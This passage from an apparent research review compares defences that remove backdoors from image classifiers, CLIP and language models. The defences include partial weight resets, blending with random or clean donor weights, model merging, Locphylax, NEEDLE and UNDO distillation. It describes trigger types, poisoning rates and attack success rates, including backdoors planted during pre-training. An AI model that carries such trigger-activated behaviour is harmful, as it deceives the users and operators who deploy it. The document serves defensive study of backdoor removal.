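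L_clean + c⟨w, w_old⟩

The inner product ⟨w, w_old⟩ is large when the two sets of weights point the same way, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The length of w stays fixed because training could otherwise reduce the loss by making w very large in the direction opposite to w_old.

The table gives the average ASR in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets. The attackers had poisoned at most 5% of the training images. The networks were ResNets, except on Tiny ImageNet, where the researchers used a pre-trained image transformer.

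| Treatment | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.81 (94.06) | 82.13 (97.40) | 95.41 (85.22) |
| Reset classifier, train everything | 43.90 (93.43) | 67.04 (97.29) | 1.90 (80.38) |
| Reset classifier and freeze it | 11.75 (91.50) | 43.87 (95.19) | 0.01 (71.51) |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 0.52 (93.07) | 0.41 (96.17) | 0.19 (79.67) |

Resetting the classifier and retraining normally weakened the backdoor somewhat in the ResNets but was not enough to remove it. In eight CIFAR-10 tests with 1% or 0.5% of the images poisoned, the average attack success rate was 52.60%, compared with 74.36% for plain fine-tuning. The earlier layers still held features that respond to the trigger, and a new classifier can learn to use them again. Freezing the random classifier forces the earlier layers to change instead, which removed much more of the backdoor but lowered clean accuracy.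 The penalty has a similar effect with a smaller loss of clean accuracy.

Min and colleagues also found that plain fine-tuning worked against the four attacks they examined when the share of poisoned images was high, usually 10% or more, but failed at lower rates. Their plots suggest that with few poisoned images, the network places triggered images close to clean images of the attacker's class, which makes the two hard to separate. A high rate doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning works, since Blended survived it at a 10% rate in the tests by Lin and colleagues. The failures at low rates are still a reason for caution about the random mask, because *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* reports results at lower poisoning rates only for BadNets.

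The Adaptive-Blend attack is designed to make triggered and clean images hard to separate. Feature Shift Tuning reduced its attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 83.03% to 1.37%, while resetting the classifier and retraining it as usual left the rate at 48.67%.

### Later retests

Some of these methods have done less well in other researchers' tests. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) tested TSBD and Feature Shift Tuning against six attacks. The attacks poisoned 10% of the training images, and the defences had clean images equal in number to 5% of the training set. The paper also tested FT-SAM, which fine-tunes the model without resetting any weights and looks for weights whose loss stays low when they are changed slightly. The table gives the average ASR in per cent.

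| Method | Original result, CIFAR-10 | Retest, CIFAR-10 | Retest, GTSRB | Retest, CIFAR-10 with a larger ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSBD | 2.18 | 47.38 | 74.99 | 27.49 |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 0.52 | 39.93 | 35.53 | 21.46 |
| FT-SAM | – | 2.02 | 34.09 | 6.46 |

FT-SAM outperformed both resets in all three retests, though only narrowly for Feature Shift Tuning on GTSRB. On CIFAR-10, Feature Shift Tuning reduced the ASR of WaNet to 2.23% but left that of BadNets at 100%. TSBD left the BadNets ASR at 91.38% and lowered clean accuracy to 29.22%, which looks more like a badly tuned run than a typical result. Lin and colleagues had reported an ASR of 1.31% and a clean accuracy of 90.72% for TSBD against an attack also called BadNets.

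Iwahana and colleagues were promoting their own method, so they had less reason to find the best settings for its rivals. The same is true of *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*, which retested Feature Shift Tuning on CIFAR-10 with only 500 clean images. The average ASR was 11.44% in an 18-layer ResNet and 46.18% in VGG-19. In ResNets trained on datasets with more classes, the method removed nearly all of the backdoors but reduced clean accuracy by 18.7 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and by 26.5 points on Tiny ImageNet.

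Neither comparison covers the random mask or cloning, so the published averages for those methods deserve similar caution. Poor tuning isn't much of an excuse, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger has to choose the settings without being able to check whether they work.

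## Does the approach work on large pre-trained models?

A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no test in which researchers blended a backdoored language model with random weights and then retrained it. Lee and colleagues blended language models with noise, but to remove known abilities. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from a method that pushes a vision-language model away from its poisoned state without adding noise to the weights, and from methods that mix a poisoned language model with another trained model instead of random weights.

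### Pushing CLIP away from its poisoned state

OpenAI's CLIP model turns images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. It classifies a photograph by finding which of several captions, such as "an image of a banana", has the embedding closest to the photograph's. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-caption pairs, so few recipients of a poisoned copy could afford to train a new model from scratch.

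Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, clean such a copy by fine-tuning. Despite the name, their method (PAR) does not perturb the weights directly. It perturbs the embeddings, and the weights change only because training adjusts them to achieve this. For images, the distance from the poisoned model is

S = average over images x of ‖φ(x) − φ_P(x)‖²

where φ(x) is the embedding from the model under repair and φ_P(x) is the embedding from a frozen poisoned copy. Captions have a matching distance. Training minimises

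L_CLIP − ½(S_image + S_text)

and each S drops out of the formula once it exceeds a threshold τ. L_CLIP is CLIP's ordinary training loss, which is low when images match their own captions, so it provides the recovery.

All the embeddings have length 1, so S equals 2 minus twice the average cosine similarity. The researchers set τ to 2.15, which corresponds to a similarity of about −0.08, so the new embeddings end up roughly at right angles to the old ones. But CLIP's answers depend only on how image and caption embeddings compare with each other, so if training rotated them all together, S would be large and the backdoor would still work as before. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the push removes backdoors.

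Singh and colleagues poisoned 2,000 of 400,000 training pairs so that the trigger made CLIP classify images containing it as "banana". They then cleaned the model with 250,000 other pairs. They compared PAR with CleanCLIP, which fine-tunes on heavily altered images and captions, and with RoCLIP, which they adapted from training from scratch to fine-tuning. The table gives the ASR in per cent for a CLIP model with a ResNet image encoder.

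| Trigger | Poisoned model | RoCLIP | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of noise | 99.2 | 75.1 | 14.5 | 6.3 |
| Patch of stripes | 99.8 | 82.0 | 62.3 | 42.4 |
| Noise over the whole image | 99.4 | 1.5 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| Stripes over the whole image | 95.6 | 7.0 | 61.8 | 0.1 |
| Faint triangles | 85.7 | 37.1 | 48.7 | 10.3 |
| The word "Watermarked" | 95.6 | 59.1 | 42.4 | 18.1 |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 99.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
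| Patch optimised against the model (BadCLIP) | 98.8 | – | 40.1 | 30.4 |

Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from about 57% to 53% with PAR or CleanCLIP, and to 47–48% with RoCLIP. PAR did at least as well as CleanCLIP on every trigger, though the researchers had designed the stripe, triangle and text triggers to get past methods that rely on altered images. PAR still left two of the patch backdoors working on roughly a third or more of triggered images.

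In a larger CLIP model, PAR reduced the ASR of the striped patch from 100% to zero, while CleanCLIP left it at 84.5%. But PAR also lowered clean accuracy from 73.5% to 65.8%. It lowered the accuracy of an unpoisoned model too, from 59.6% to 54.3%, so defenders who use it on suspicion alone can lose accuracy even if there is no backdoor.

Measuring the ASR on a single task can miss a backdoor that still works on another. In a CLIP model with a transformer image encoder, PAR reduced the ASR of the triangle trigger to 15.9% when the model classified photographs. When the same model retrieved captions for photographs, the trigger still made it return the attacker's caption 91.5% of the time.

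It is also unclear how much the push contributes, because PAR uses higher learning rates than CleanCLIP. With CleanCLIP's learning-rate schedule, PAR left an ASR of 25.4% for stripes over the whole image, compared with 0.1% with its own schedule. Raising CleanCLIP's peak learning rate by half reduced the ASR of the striped patch from 62.3% to 16.8% and lowered accuracy by about three points. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the weights moving further from the poisoned ones. That supports the general idea behind a reset, but it also suggests, as the Sleeper Agents replication did, that a higher learning rate can account for much of a backdoor's removal. The main comparison doesn't include plain fine-tuning at PAR's learning rates, which would have isolated the effect of the push.

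### Fine-mixing: a reset with clean weights

Many of the language models that people download are fine-tuned versions of a public pre-trained model. If the attacker did only the fine-tuning, a clean set of weights with the same layout is available from the original developer. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, use those weights where a masked reset would use random ones:

θ' = (1−m)⊙θ + m⊙θ_pre

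Here θ_pre is the clean pre-trained model, and m is 1 for each weight the defender replaces. The reserve ratio ρ is the share of weights kept from the suspect model. After mixing, the defender fine-tunes all the weights on a small clean dataset.

The researchers tested this on BERT, mostly with only 64 labelled sentences and 640 updates. To choose ρ, they started from zero and raised it until clean accuracy passed a threshold, which was two to three points below normal for judging the sentiment of reviews. A defender can follow this rule without knowing the trigger, so it would suit a random reset too. However, they checked accuracy on the validation set, so the defender needs labelled data beyond those 64 sentences.

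The researchers added a step for word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word at the model's input. A rare trigger word may never occur in the clean data, in which case retraining won't correct its embedding. The defender therefore restores the 200 embeddings that changed most, after allowing for how common each word is. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes this step as especially useful against attacks that poison the embeddings. Against one such attack, adding the step to Fine-mixing lowered the ASR from 44.63% to 14.25%.

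The table shows averages over seven attacks on each review dataset, in per cent. Every received model had an ASR of 100%.

| Dataset | ASR, plain fine-tuning | ASR, zeroed weights then fine-tuning | ASR, Fine-mixing | Clean accuracy, received model | Clean accuracy, Fine-mixing | Clean accuracy, clean BERT trained on 64 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 16.64 | 91.70 | 89.53 | 76.10 |
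| IMDB | 99.99 | 100.0 | 17.92 | 93.28 | 91.56 | 69.46 |
| Amazon | 100.0 | 99.69 | 12.03 | 95.46 | 93.55 | 82.57 |

Not all of the remaining 12–18% is due to the backdoor. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) found that an unpoisoned BERT gave the attacker's answer on 8.6% of SST-2 sentences containing rare trigger words.

The last column is a useful control that the random-mask experiments on image classifiers lacked. A defender who discarded the suspect model and trained clean BERT on the same 64 sentences would reach only 76.10% on SST-2, about 13 points lower than by keeping some of the suspect weights.

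Fine-mixing worked less well on harder tasks that compare two sentences, even though the researchers accepted a loss of about ten points of accuracy. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, one backdoor still had an attack success rate of 86.02% after retraining on 64 examples, compared with 21.85% after retraining on 512. Backdoors learned together with the task were usually harder to remove than those added to a model already trained on the task.

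### Zeros in place of clean weights

Zhang and colleagues' test of zeroing weights is the closest comparison here to a random reset because, like random values, zeros contain no knowledge of language. For a simple trigger word on SST-2, the defender could replace 90% of the weights with pre-trained ones and still pass the accuracy threshold, but could zero only 20%, which was too little to remove the backdoor.

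Zeroing worked only after the researchers lowered the accuracy threshold to 80%. It left an ASR of 21.85% and a clean accuracy of 80.05%. Clean BERT trained on the same sentences scores 76.10%, so a defender would gain only about four points of accuracy by keeping the received weights instead of discarding them.

The extra step for word embeddings does not explain the difference. Without it, Fine-mixing still left a lower average ASR on SST-2 (about 25%) than zeroing did with it (62%). Random resets may work better than this comparison suggests, because the researchers zeroed the largest weights rather than a random selection, and 64 sentences are very little data for repairing a damaged language model.

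Choosing weights at random, which an attacker can't predict, also did better than a variant of Fine-mixing in which the defender keeps the weights that fine-tuning had changed most. Those weights presumably matter most for the task, but keeping them left an average ASR of 25.42% on SST-2, compared with 16.64% for a random choice. The gap was wider when the attacker limited the change in the trigger word's embedding so that the defender would not restore it, with an ASR of 59.46% for the variant and 21.85% for the random choice.

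### What a clean donor supplies

Some algebra shows why clean weights are so much more useful than random ones. Write the received weights as θ = θ_pre + Δ, where Δ is everything that fine-tuning changed, including both the new task and the backdoor. Blending every weight with the clean donor gives

(1−α)θ + αθ_pre = θ_pre + (1−α)Δ

Blending with random weights gives

(1−α)θ + αβN = (1−α)θ_pre + (1−α)Δ + αβN

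Blending with the donor weakens only what the attacker's fine-tuning changed and leaves the model's general knowledge of language intact. Blending with random weights weakens that knowledge too, and adds noise to it. Retraining then has to restore both the model's knowledge of language and its skill at the task, which a few dozen film reviews can't do.

The same algebra shows that a donor can fail if the attacker put the backdoor in during pre-training, because the backdoor is then part of θ_pre and blending leaves it intact. The Latin-word backdoor in the Gaperon models was put in this way. Random weights do not have this weakness, because a defender can generate them without trusting anyone.

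A suitable donor may also not exist. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* points out that blending defences need either clean training data or a clean model trained on such data, and that the victim of the data-stealing backdoor it describes has neither.

### Merging with models that may be poisoned too

Arora and colleagues relax the requirement for a clean donor. They average the weights of several models with the same layout and do no retraining:

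W' = (W_1 + W_2 + … + W_n) / n

Averaging a model with one other model is a dense blend with α = 0.5 that uses the other model's weights instead of random weights. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, for BERT models trained on SST-2. In the rows that combine several poisoned models, each one has a different backdoor from the set of five.

| Models averaged | Share of each model | Rare words | Inserted sentence | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Words typical of one label |
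|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model alone | All | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.7 | 97.9 | 81.5 |
| Poisoned and clean | 1/2 | 59.3 | 34.7 | 38.5 | 66.1 | 58.0 |
| Five poisoned | 1/5 | 17.3 | 4.0 | 20.6 | 37.2 | 48.6 |
| Five poisoned and one clean | 1/6 | 12.7 | 3.9 | 19.2 | 32.0 | 47.5 |
| Clean model alone | All | 8.6 | 3.8 | 16.8 | 21.5 | 41.4 |

Clean accuracy stayed at about 93% throughout, without any repair. A half-and-half blend with full-strength random weights would be very unlikely to manage that.

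Merging five poisoned models worked better than merging one poisoned model with one clean model. Dilution probably explains much of this, because each poisoned model's share of the weights fell from a half to a fifth. A fairer test would have given the clean model four-fifths of the weight.

Guided Module Substitution, described in *Cut the Deadwood Out* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2024), takes selected parts from a single donor. It first replaces every attention and feed-forward matrix in the suspect model with the donor's. It then restores the suspect model's matrices, one layer or one type of matrix at a time, as long as a score that rewards a low ASR and high clean accuracy keeps improving. The resulting model needs no retraining.

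The method estimates the ASR from training examples that the model classifies with unusual confidence, many of which are likely to be poisoned. The estimate requires access to at least a small part of the attacker's training data. A company that unknowingly trained on poisoned data has this access, but someone who only downloaded the weights does not.

For RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT, the method left ASRs of 1.9–10.4% on SST-2 across four attacks, while plain averaging with the same donor left 56–84%. But clean accuracy fell from about 96% to 91–92%. The donor, which Tong and colleagues had trained on other film reviews, scored 89.1% with a similarly low ASR, so using it alone would have been only two or three points less accurate than merging. The method was much more worthwhile on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, where the donor scored only 70.2% and the merged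 models scored 90–93% with ASRs of 2.4–6.5%. On three language models with about 7 billion parameters, merging left ASRs of 3.5–16.4%, mostly close to the rate for unpoisoned models.

Tong and colleagues also tried poisoned donors. The suspect model's trigger was a set of rare words.

| Donor's backdoor | ASR after merging (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure as the trigger | 4.5 | 95.4 |
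| Rare words, different from the suspect model's | 6.9 | 87.8 |
| The same rare words | 100.0 | 95.8 |

They consider an identical backdoor in both models to be rare in practice. That seems right if the models come from unrelated attackers. But if somebody poisoned the pre-trained model that both descend from, the donor and the suspect model could have inherited the same backdoor. The reported rates also appear to cover only the suspect model's trigger, so they don't show whether the merged model acquired the donor's backdoor.

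### What a random reset has to compete with

Locphylax, which Lin and colleagues propose in *Backdoor Collapse*, requires no clean donor and no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes. The defender first plants two backdoors with known triggers, each of which makes the model reply "What can I say". An extra loss term makes the model's internal responses to the two triggers more similar in its last layer. In the researchers' tests, the model's responses to the attacker's unknown trigger tended to join this cluster, and the trigger tended to produce the same reply. The defender then trains the model to answer normally when the known triggers are present, which also removes most of the unknown backdoor's effect.

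Lin and colleagues also retested Fine-mixing on models much larger than BERT. The table gives the average ASR in per cent over three triggers: a word, a phrase and a long passage.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.60 | 94.98 | 99.33 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 41.47 | 90.29 | 89.58 |
| Fine-mixing | 18.73 | 27.49 | 9.42 |
| Locphylax | 5.88 | 2.92 | 4.42 |

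Fine-mixing still works at this size and did far better than plain fine-tuning, but its results ranged from 1.25% for the phrase in Qwen to 52.50% for the long passage in Llama. Locphylax averaged 4.41% over all nine cases. Neither method noticeably reduced the models' accuracy.

The mild backdoor in this test made the model put "Aha" before its verdict on a film review. Locphylax also worked on models that attackers had poisoned by editing weights or by manipulating the rewards in reinforcement learning. It was less effective when the trigger was a sentence structure and the target was harmful advice, leaving an ASR of 23.07%. Unlike the successful dummy backdoors, Locphylax's planted reply had nothing to do with the attacker's aim, yet it still worked. The extra loss term may explain this, but nobody has tested the two methods side by side.

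Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, so Iwahana and colleagues include examples of refusals in the training data. A random reset would presumably damage this tendency more, making such examples even more important in the retraining that follows.

If the defender has discovered the trigger, much more precise repairs are possible. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* compares a model's average internal activity on triggered and ordinary prompts, and takes the difference as the backdoor's direction b. Its method, NEEDLE, then edits the matrices through which each of the middle and late layers passes on its results:

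W' = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

Here u is the part of b outside four directions associated with refusing harmful requests. After the edit, bᵀW' = 0, so the matrix can no longer produce output along b, while its output along the four refusal directions stays the same. A further small correction deals with the side effects of edits to earlier layers. None of this involves retraining by gradient descent.

The table gives averages over six attacks. Overwrite fine-tuning also uses the trigger, inserting it into ordinary prompts and training the model to answer them normally. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence on clean prompts between each model as received and as repaired, shown as a range over both models.

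| Method | ASR, Gemma-3-4B (%) | ASR, Qwen3-4B (%) | Change in ordinary outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.50 | 99.08 | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 69.25 | 65.42 | 0.54–0.57 |
| Overwrite fine-tuning | 29.42 | 29.58 | 0.50–0.55 |
| NEEDLE | 1.67 | 5.00 | 0.03–0.11 |

NEEDLE reduced scores on tests of ability by less than 1% on average. It was least effective against backdoors that made the model refuse harmless requests, leaving an attack success rate of up to 15.5%. This is because that behaviour overlaps with the refusals the method protects.

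Two of the paper's variations, both tested on one backdoor in Gemma, are relevant to mixing random weights into a whole model. Editing all the layers instead of only the middle and late ones reduced the ASR from 3% to zero, but increased the loss of ability from 0.21% to 4.05%. Removing the backdoor's direction without protecting refusals increased harmful answers by 14 percentage points, compared with about 6 when the method protected them. Random mixing changes every layer and doesn't protect refusals, so it would rely on retraining to restore both ability and refusals.

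Neither paper included a random reset in its comparisons. NEEDLE requires the defender to know the trigger, and Fine-mixing requires a clean donor. Locphylax requires neither, so it is the method a random blend would have to outperform.

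## How strong must the reset be, and how much retraining does it cost?

No published experiment seems to have measured how much of a backdoor survives at each blend strength. In the closest work, Lee and colleagues varied the blend strength in language models and measured how thoroughly the models lost a known ability and how much retraining it took to repair them. A reader commenting on their online summary suggested testing the method against a kind of backdoor and said the result would depend on how much noise it takes to remove one, but nobody in the discussion gave a figure.

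### UNDO: suppress, damage, distil

The method is UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. It has three steps:

1. Suppress the unwanted ability by fine-tuning the model on examples of it. The main technique, MaxEnt, makes the model as uncertain as possible on those examples while preserving its performance on everything else.
2. Copy the suppressed model and blend the copy with random weights, using the mixing coefficient α and noise scale β.
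3. Distil the undamaged suppressed model into the damaged copy, using unlabelled pre-training data.

The distillation data can include the unwanted subject, because a teacher that no longer shows an ability gives the student little to copy.

Lee and colleagues tested this on two small models they had trained themselves. The first had 100 million parameters and was trained on about two billion tokens, half English and half Korean. They tried to remove its Korean. The second had 300 million parameters and could do all four arithmetic operations. They tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

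Suppression was quick. After at most 100 steps, the first model's loss on Korean had risen from 3.47 to 12.38, while its loss on English had risen only from 4.94 to 4.99. In the second model, ten steps reduced accuracy on multiplication and division from 86.75% to 1.25%, but also reduced accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%.

To find out whether the ability was really gone, the researchers retrained each finished model on it for 500 steps, at ten learning rates, and recorded the best score that any rate achieved. They then placed the result on a scale:

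robustness = (P_UNDO − P_suppressed) / (P_filtered − P_suppressed)

Each P is a model's performance on the unwanted ability after relearning. P_suppressed is for the model that went through step 1 only, and P_filtered is for a model trained from scratch on data without the unwanted subject. A score of 0 means the ability returns as easily as it does in the suppressed model, and a score of 1 means it is as hard to teach as it is to a model that never had it.

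Perfect filtering is a hard standard to match. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model that had unlearned a subject with RMU, a common method, returned to its old level within 50 steps of retraining, while a strictly filtered model took 350. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) finds that the gap between RMU and filtering widens as models grow. *DETER* (2026) made a subject even harder to learn than filtering does, by suppressing it throughout pre-training. To remove a backdoor, though, it would be enough to match a model that never had it.

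### Robustness and compute rise together

Lee and colleagues tried eleven values of α from 0.1 to 0.8, with β fixed at 0.1. They distilled each student until it regained 95% of the teacher's performance or completed one pass through the pre-training data.

Higher α made the unwanted ability harder to relearn and the wanted ones slower to recover. For Korean, robustness rose roughly linearly with compute, and even α = 0.2 made a noticeable difference. For multiplication and division, robustness improved meaningfully only from about α = 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched perfect filtering with 60–80% of the compute and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data. A robustness of 50% took around 30% of the compute of training from scratch. One commenter called that "brutally expensive", and Lee and colleagues replied that it does take a lot of compute, but that nobody could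 trade compute for robustness at all before.

The true saving may be smaller, because the 60–80% figure is measured in training steps, and a distillation step runs the teacher as well as training the student. A forward pass takes about a third of the work of a training step, by the usual estimate, so a teacher of the same size adds about a third. On that basis, 60–80% of the steps takes 80–107% of the computation. A defender with trusted text can avoid the extra computation by training on the text directly. UNDO can't do this with its full dataset, because the raw Korean text would teach the model Korean again.

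However, better distillation might take much less compute. The researchers were surprised that distilling into a fully random student took about as long as pre-training. They suspect that they used a poor temperature setting, or trained the original models so briefly that distillation could not have been much quicker.

### Shrinking mattered more than noise

In a second sweep, Lee and colleagues combined four values of α (0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7) with four of β (0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1). Robustness and the amount of retraining needed both depended mainly on α. Noise helped when α was 0.1. At higher α, β made less difference, and the smaller values usually did as well as β = 1 or better.

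This is a little surprising because those settings change the weights so differently. At α = 0.7, if the received and random weights have equal length, the blended weights have a cosine similarity with the received weights of over 0.99 at β = 0.05 but only 0.39 at β = 1. Changing the direction of the weights was evidently not what made Korean hard to relearn. The cause may have been the shrinking, or the longer distillation that heavy shrinking requires. The sweep can't separate these because α affected both.

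Applying the finding to image classifiers is risky. Shrinking alone leaves a simple ReLU classifier's predictions unchanged, so β could matter much more for image classifiers.

Lee and colleagues also tried adding the noise in several steps. Adding it all at once made distillation faster for the same gain in robustness, though they did not explore this thoroughly. A single strong blend also still allows a low final loss in a larger model if plenty of training follows. Mallik and colleagues varied the shrinking factor α when enlarging a language model from 32 to 286 million parameters, and α = 0.6 fell in the range with low final loss. Shrinking too little left the new model dominated by the old weights.

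A very weak blend could even be counterproductive. In one of their attacks on unlearned models, Lee and colleagues blended the weights at α = 0.05 before relearning. Models treated with RepNoise, a rival defence, were much more vulnerable to this than to other attacks. Light blending can apparently reduce the suppression of a capability without damaging the capability itself, so a defender who blends too weakly might weaken a model's safety training and leave its backdoor intact.

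### A two-billion-parameter model with too little data

The only test on a model of practical size used Gemma-2-2B, with shrinking alone at α = 0.25. The unwanted ability was knowledge useful for biological or cyber attacks, measured with a set of multiple-choice questions called WMDP. The measure of general ability was the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%.

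UNDO made the dangerous knowledge harder to relearn in every configuration, but MMLU ended up 4.88% lower on average, and other methods reached a similar balance between the two. The researchers blame a shortage of retraining. Google had trained Gemma-2-2B on two trillion tokens, and they distilled on 300 million, or 0.015% of that. Stronger blends did not recover:

| Model | α | β | Retraining data, as a share of pre-training | Outcome |
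|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean and English, 100M | 0.6 | 0.1 | About 35% | Regained 95% of the teacher's performance |
| Arithmetic, 300M | 0.6 | 0.1 | About 20% | Regained 95% of the teacher's performance |
| Gemma-2-2B, as received | 0 | 0 | None | MMLU 55% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.015% | MMLU 49% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.35 | 0 | 0.015% | MMLU 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.015% | MMLU 25% |

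At α = 0.6, the setting that worked well on the small models, Gemma performed at chance level. If repairing Gemma took the same share of its pre-training data as repairing the small models did, it would require 400 to 700 billion tokens, at least 1,300 times what the researchers used. This extrapolation is rough. Google trained Gemma on hundreds of tokens per parameter, while the small language model had about 20, so Gemma could need a larger or smaller share.

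### What carries over to an unknown backdoor

The retraining times in these results should carry over fairly well, because how long a damaged model takes to regain its ordinary skills doesn't depend on what the defender was trying to remove.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to skip the suppression step, so the teacher still has the backdoor. Robustness then depends on whether the clean retraining data elicit any of the backdoor behaviour from the teacher.

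Lee and colleagues came close to testing this when they left the teacher unsuppressed and removed the unwanted material from the distillation data. This worked for Korean but not for a model trained on simple children's stories, where the student still did well on the material it had never seen. They attribute this failure to the teacher's probabilities, which contain more information than the text. Suppose a teacher has learned that a company has data centres in two towns, and the defender deletes every sentence about the first. When a harmless sentence mentions the second town, the teacher still gives the first a high probability, so the student learns about both. This hardly happens with Korean because Korean text is so unlike English.

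Most triggers are probably more like the Korean case, since an odd string of words has little to do with ordinary text. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) supports this. It distilled backdoored teachers with an ASR of about 20% into a clean Llama 2 model on ordinary instructions, and the students' ASR stayed below 6%. But the teachers' backdoors were already weak, and a clean student has no damaged backdoor that retraining could repair. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found that backdoors that make a model refuse requests passed weakly to students trained on the teacher's written answers, but substantially more to students trained on its probabilities, which is how UNDO distils. This gives defenders some reason to retrain on trusted text or labels, without the teacher's probabilities, if they can.

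A partial reset may also leave the student open to "subliminal learning", in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data, but only if the two started from the same weights. Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, discusses this research in a later essay, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*. A fully random student is safe from the effect, but one made by scaling the teacher's weights to 40% and adding a little noise may not be, and nobody seems to have measured how strong the reset must be to prevent it.

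Lee also warns against using the sweep to decide how much damage a particular model needs. In Lee's view, robust removal requires sufficient damage, but sufficient damage doesn't guarantee it. Lee expects the amount to vary with the model's size, how long it was trained and the ability being removed. Lee had argued in the earlier discussion that narrow abilities stored in few weights should be easier to remove. A backdoor is certainly narrower than the ability to use Korean, but not every backdoor occupies fewer weights, so it would be unwise to assume that a backdoor will be easier to remove.

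### Filling in the missing step

A defender could try to restore the suppression step by other means. If it is possible to reconstruct the trigger, suppression is straightforward. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* does this for models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Having identified a trigger, it keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model as the teacher and trains a student to minimise

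D(teacher on x ‖ student on τ(x)) + D(teacher on x ‖ student on x)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and τ(x) is the clean prompt x with the trigger inserted. The first term teaches the student to ignore the trigger, and the second keeps its ordinary answers in place. The result could serve as UNDO's suppressed teacher.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger could plant a dummy backdoor and then remove it, as Iwahana and colleagues did. Huang and colleagues tried this in 115 experiments on language-model agents. Planting the dummy backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and training it away removed almost all the rest. When a model held up to four backdoors, planting erased only about 36%. But removing one known backdoor from the group still disabled 52 of the 60 others.

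No one appears to have followed either treatment by blending the model with random weights and then distilling it. This would be the closest equivalent of UNDO for backdoors. The blend should come after suppression because it is meant to destroy what suppression leaves behind.

### Does a reset cost accuracy even with plenty of data?

Gemma's losses came from too little retraining. Zaidi and colleagues trained over 15,000 image classifiers to test resets when there is enough data. Each network had the whole training set and the same total number of updates, whether or not it was reset during training. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The "usual aids" are altered copies of the images, a penalty on large weights and a falling learning rate.

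| Dataset | Training | No reset | Shrink and perturb | Complete resets with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | No aids | 55.5 | 63.1 | 56.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | All the usual aids | 77.9 | 77.5 | 77.2 |
| ImageNet | No altered copies | 59.1 | 63.7 | – |
| ImageNet | All the usual aids | 70.8 | 69.7 | – |

As on CIFAR-10, resets help when training is crude, but they don't help and can slightly hurt when training is good. With all the aids in place, each additional reset lowered accuracy a little further. A defender who retrains competently should therefore expect the reset to reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all.

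The last column is relevant to the choice between a partial and a full reset. In crude training, partial resets beat full ones by almost seven points on the same training budget, because a network that restarts from scratch spends much of each stage catching up. Resets also made the outcome less sensitive to the training settings, which is useful to someone who can make only one or two attempts. With a poorly chosen learning rate and no penalty on large weights, ordinary training on CIFAR-100 reached 67.6%, while shrink and perturb stayed above 73% across all the settings tested.

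Results elsewhere are mixed. In *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025), a shrunk and perturbed VGG-16 network sometimes beat a fresh one, but smaller networks gained only marginally. Han and colleagues continued pre-training a language model on new data and found that a full reset could not beat keeping the old weights, even though the model had begun to learn less well. Their milder re-initialisation remained effective. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) notes that re-initialisation throws away valuable information, which hurts most when data are restricted or the model is large. Someone who receives a suspect language model typically faces both conditions.

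### Choosing a budget

Whether to reset the model depends first on how much trusted data the defender has. If the original developer trained on T tokens, and recovery from a blend of strength α takes a fraction r(α) as many, the defender needs about r(α) × T trusted tokens. Training directly on that data takes r(α) times the compute of training from scratch. Distilling from a teacher of the same size takes about 4/3 × r(α), because the teacher must also run. Distillation therefore saves no compute once r(α) reaches 0.75, which is within the range that UNDO needed to match perfect filtering.

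*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* retrained its reset networks, which were small image classifiers, on 2,500 images for 100 passes, or 250,000 image presentations. Zaidi and colleagues trained theirs on 50,000 images for 200 passes, or ten million presentations, which is 40 times as many. Even ten million small images is little work for a modern processor, so anyone who has the full trusted dataset is probably better off training a new classifier, and the reset is for people who have only the 2,500 images.

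A defender with very little data cannot train a usable model from scratch. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a method for keeping a language model's skill in one field and discarding the rest. It reports that a randomly initialised model trained only on that field's data never learned to write and scored nearly 0%. The defender therefore has to keep some of the received weights, and can choose α by a threshold on clean accuracy, as in Fine-mixing.

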